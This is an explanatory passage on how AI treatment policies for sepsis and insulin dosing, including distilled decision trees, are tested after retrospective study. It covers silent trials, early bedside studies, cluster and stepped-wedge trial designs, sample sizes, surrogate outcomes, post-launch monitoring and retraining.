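Good results at one hospital may not hold at another. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent validation, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A treatment policy may be even harder to transfer than an alert, because its mistakes can compound.

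### The silent trial

During a silent trial, with the tree's output hidden from the treating staff, researchers can measure how often an input is missing, how old the latest lactate result is, and how many patients fall outside the tree's scope. They should also compare each dose the tree recommended in real time with the dose it would have recommended from the completed chart. If late charting changes 10% of the recommendations, the earlier tests on completed records were too favourable.

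Clinicians can then review the decisions where the tree and the treating doctor differed, preferably without knowing the source of each dose. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits without knowing whether the suggested diagnoses and orders came from one of two models or from the original clinician. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" in sepsis and a severe form of lung failure. Such a review can catch clearly unsafe doses, but it cannot show which of two reasonable doses is better.

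If reviewers find no unsafe advice in 1,000 independent recommendations, the true rate of unsafe recommendations could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if each patient receives 18 recommendations, about 5% of patients would receive at least one unsafe recommendation. Recommendations for the same patient are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A silent trial also has the same limitation as past records, because clinicians still choose every dose. If the tree would have started a vasopressor at noon but the doctor did not, its recommendation at four o'clock is for a patient who never received the drug.

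Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that supported the AI Clinician, announced that the next step was a trial in UK hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan for the first study, XP1, to test the system in two NHS trusts without showing its output to the clinicians on duty. The study's aim, according to Imperial College London's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, was to confirm that the software worked reliably in real time in four intensive care units. But MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for the next study, describes XP1 as showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, which suggests a more limited test than running the software continuously on a ward.

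### First use at the bedside

The next step is a small study in which clinicians see the advice while treating patients. Festor and colleagues argue against skipping this step, citing an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when clinicians used it.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting these early studies. According to the review *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it concentrates on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers must describe the intended patients and users, how the system fits into care, and how it might affect outcomes. They must also report errors, how far users followed the advice, and any changes to the system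 during the study. The guideline sets no minimum results, so researchers could satisfy every item and still conclude that the system was dangerous. For later trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the report, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

Researchers might first test a sepsis decision tree in two units, on day shifts, with a senior doctor present. The treating doctor enters a dose, sees the tree's recommendation, and then confirms or changes the dose. The researchers record both doses, the time taken and the reason for any override. They should stop if doctors accept advice that a panel would call unsafe, or if the tree delays treatment. Fifty patients would be too few to tell whether the tree had changed mortality.

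Imperial planned a similar study, XP2, in four London intensive care units. According to MedPath's entry, bedside computers would run the AI Clinician live for adults in the first 24 hours of sepsis. Senior doctors would say whether each recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. The study aimed to enrol 64 participants and prepare for a large randomised trial. It was due to finish in June 2023, but a later copy of the registry record, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown and the last update as February 2023. No results appear to be public.

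Zhao suggests that every study publish an "evidence card" naming the highest stage it has reached. The card for Lan and colleagues' distilled trees would be marked "retrospective analysis", no matter how high the trees' fidelity.

### Insulin dosing has gone further

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an insulin-dosing policy on the past records of 12,981 hospital patients and tested it on patients. In a blinded review, experts rated its insulin regimens above those of junior and intermediate doctors and slightly below those of senior doctors.

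The researchers then installed the system in a hospital, where endocrinologists reviewed 40 regimens for 20 patients and judged about 70% acceptable at first review. The team separately measured the share of regimens the doctors adopted, which was lower at first but reached 77.5% at a second review at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but it does not show that the doctors got better at telling good regimens from bad ones.

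In a final study, 16 patients received five days of insulin guided by the system, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The study had no control group, and patients in a specialist ward might well have improved without the system.

Several of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial of an AI insulin system, which they do not describe as reinforcement learning. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with senior physicians in 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the AI and 73.6% with the physicians alone. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which met the trial's preset criterion that the AI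 be no more than 6 points worse. Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial provides almost no evidence on whether they would have caught a bad one.

Insulin is easier to test than sepsis treatment because glucose responds within hours and a sensor records the result. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, two endocrinologists could set reference doses for past patients by looking at the later glucose readings. No such reference exists for vasopressor doses in sepsis. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* reports that even for drugs that are easier to monitor, most AI dosing studies report predictive accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

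### The trial tests clinicians using the policy

Patients are treated according to a mixture of accepted, altered and ignored advice, which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. A trial should therefore compare care in units that have the tree with care in units that don't, and count every patient in their assigned group even if the doctor ignored the advice.

Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors did not would bring confounding back. For example, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on TREWS, a sepsis alert studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But nobody randomised their response times, and clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or to patients with clearer symptoms. For similar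 reasons, *Precision medicine in sepsis* calls for randomised comparisons of any AI treatment recommendation.

### Why not randomise individual patients?

A trial that randomises individual patients can underestimate the effect of a three-question tree, because a doctor who has used the tree for one patient still remembers it when treating a control patient. Drug trials avoid this problem, since giving a drug to one patient does not give it to the next. If the tree reduces mortality from 30% to 27%, and doctors carry half of that benefit over to the control patients, mortality in the control group falls to 28.5% and the trial measures only half of the tree's effect.

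This spill-over would bias results against the distilled policy in particular, because nobody can memorise a neural network. The easier a tree is to learn, the more an individually randomised trial may underestimate its benefit.

Researchers can randomise clinicians instead. One trial listed on PlainTrial assigns 70 primary care providers to either usual care or electronic prompts to stop high-risk drugs, with the prompts adapted by reinforcement learning. Randomising clinicians is harder in intensive care, where several doctors treat the same patient over three days and discuss cases with each other, so the policy can influence care in the comparison group. Randomising whole units reduces this influence, but units differ in their patients and staffing, so the trial needs many of them.

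A pilot study in Seoul, listed in Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, assigned doctors to work with or without generative AI for a period, then switched them. This design would work poorly for a sepsis tree, because doctors can't unlearn the tree when they switch back to usual care. A *stepped-wedge* trial avoids this problem by starting every unit with usual care and having each adopt the tree permanently on a randomly chosen date. The researchers must adjust for anything else that changed over time, such as a new guideline.

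### A trial that isolates distillation

To find out whether distillation itself helps, researchers would need four groups of units:

- usual care
- the complex policy's recommended dose
- the complex policy's dose with an explanation
- the distilled policy, with its rules visible.

Comparing the first three groups separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. The distilled policy has to match or beat both versions of the complex policy. As in the user test proposed earlier, decisions where the two policies disagree need separate analysis. Training, screen layout and the timing of advice should be the same in all three AI groups.

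*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested three of these conditions on a small scale. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with an AI dose, and finally with an AI dose and an explanation. The fixed order makes it hard to separate the explanation's effect from the effect of practice on the task, and no condition used a distilled policy.

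The number of patients per group needed to detect a difference in mortality is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Mortality in the two groups | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 27% | about 3,550 |
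| 30% and 28.5% | about 14,400 |
| 28% and 27% | about 31,300 |

The second row shows the result if clinicians follow the policy only enough to get half of its benefit. The third row shows a plausible difference between a complex policy and its distilled copy. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Randomising units raises these figures further. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same unit, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. The number of patients needed per group rises from 3,550 to about 10,600, or 54 units. Four groups would require 216 units, before any correction for making several comparisons. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* is a randomised trial with a planned enrolment of 1,000, and it had not started recruiting in May 2026. If 30% of patients died under usual care, a trial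 with 500 patients in each of two groups could reliably detect only a fall to about 22% or lower.

A four-group mortality trial is therefore unrealistic for now. Researchers could compare the forms of advice in simulations, where they can plant errors and measure doses. They could then test the most promising version against usual care in a two-group trial. This trial would show whether that version saves lives, but the evidence for any advantage of distillation would come only from the simulations.

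### Smaller outcomes

A trial needs fewer patients if it measures lactate, organ failure, hours of low blood pressure or days without a vasopressor. But improving such a measurement does not necessarily help patients. In 2004, López and colleagues reported a trial of a drug that raised blood pressure in septic shock by blocking nitric oxide. Shock resolved in more patients on the drug than on placebo, but 59% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% of those on placebo.

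An outcome is especially misleading if the policy controls it directly. Because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor, it could score badly on vasopressor-free days even if more patients survived. A policy that withheld the drug too long could score well on the same measure among survivors.

Compliance with a standard is another convenient measure. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* describes a language model that checks patient charts against SEP-1, an American standard for sepsis care, so that hospitals can send feedback to the treating teams. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a 2026 randomised trial, compliance was 82.9% among physicians who received this feedback and 70.1% among those who did not. The trial found no significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day mortality. With only 301 patients, it could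 easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths, but the improvement in compliance is not a substitute for one.

### Trials of bedside rules

Simple decision rules have a longer record of this kind of testing. When Stiell and colleagues introduced the Ottawa ankle rules at one hospital in the 1990s, ankle X-rays fell by 28% there and rose by 2% at a comparison hospital. The group later ran cluster-randomised trials of two other rules, one for neck injuries and one for head injuries, each in 12 Canadian emergency departments. In the neck-injury trial, imaging fell by about 13% in the hospitals that adopted the rule and rose by a similar amount in the others. In the head-injury trial, CT scans increased in both groups. Both rules were short and well validated, so a rule with these qualities does not always lead doctors to order fewer scans.

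Early goal-directed therapy is a closer precedent for a sepsis tree. Doctors gave fluid until the pressure in a central vein reached a target, then a vasopressor if blood pressure was still low. If the oxygen level in the vein remained low, they gave blood or a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. Rivers and colleagues tested this protocol on 263 patients at one American hospital and reported in 2001 that 30.5% of those assigned to it died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. Three larger trials published in 2014 and 2015, with more than 4,000 patients in total, found no benefit over usual care, which had probably improved by then.

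A readable protocol can also do harm. In a 2017 trial by Andrews and colleagues of about 210 patients in Zambia, 48% of those treated under a protocol of early fluids and vasopressors died in hospital, compared with 33% of those given usual care. A distilled tree that did well in Boston or London would need another trial before being used in a hospital with few ventilators.

### Monitoring after launch

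Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's actions, patient outcomes, subgroup results, overrides and data quality. A serious change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the previous version or a new prospective study. The hospital should define what counts as a serious change before launch, because people may defend the system once it is in use.

Drift is a change in the patients, measurements or practice that makes earlier evidence less relevant. A short tree makes some kinds of drift easy to spot, because staff can plot the weekly share of patients who reach each leaf. If a new laboratory analyser reads lactate 0.3 mmol/L too high, more patients will cross the threshold of 4 mmol/L and receive extra fluid even though they are no sicker.

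If clinicians start overriding the policy more often at one leaf of the decision tree, the cause could be a new guideline, a charting problem or a bad threshold. A drop in overrides may mean that clinicians have stopped checking the recommendations. The hospital can test for this by occasionally showing them simulated patients with unsafe recommended doses.

A single hospital may treat only 100 septic patients a year in a subgroup, such as those with a particular condition. If their true mortality is 30%, the observed rate can fall between 21% and 39% by chance. A rise in true mortality to 36% could therefore go unnoticed for years, so hospitals using the same tree should pool their results.

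Clinicians may become worse at choosing doses themselves, which matters when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible example in four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Asking doctors to enter a dose before they see the tree would keep them in practice and let the hospital track their unaided choices.

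### When the teacher changes

Developers may want to retrain the teacher policy on newer records, but those records will include doses that clinicians gave because the tree recommended them. If clinicians originally agreed with the tree in 70% of decisions and now follow it in half of the others, its agreement with recorded care rises to 85% without any improvement in the policy. The developers should therefore record which doses clinicians chose before seeing the tree's advice.

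A new teacher also requires a new tree. Small changes in the data can change CART's first split, so two trees may recommend nearly the same doses but look very different. A nurse who has memorised the old tree may then mispredict the new tree's recommendations. A new tree can also have the same shape as the old one but a threshold different enough to change treatment.

Developers should first run both trees on the same patients. If the trees differ in 3% of decisions and the differences are independent, about 42% of patients with 18 decisions would receive at least one different recommendation. The original trial does not cover the doses that differ.

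| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout, same rules | Reading test with clinicians |
| New tree, same teacher | Fidelity by severity, outcome estimates, safety limits, reading test and silent trial |
| Retrained teacher and new tree | All of the above, plus checks of the new data and an early live study; a new randomised trial if many doses change |
| New drug, patient group or time step | Every stage, starting with problem formulation |

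Each version needs its own number in the override log so that staff can trace a dose to the rules that produced it. The hospital should also keep the old tree available in case the new one fails. Automatic retraining would make it almost impossible to keep up with these checks. A hospital whose tree has passed a trial would usually do better to leave it unchanged until monitoring reveals a problem or new evidence changes practice.
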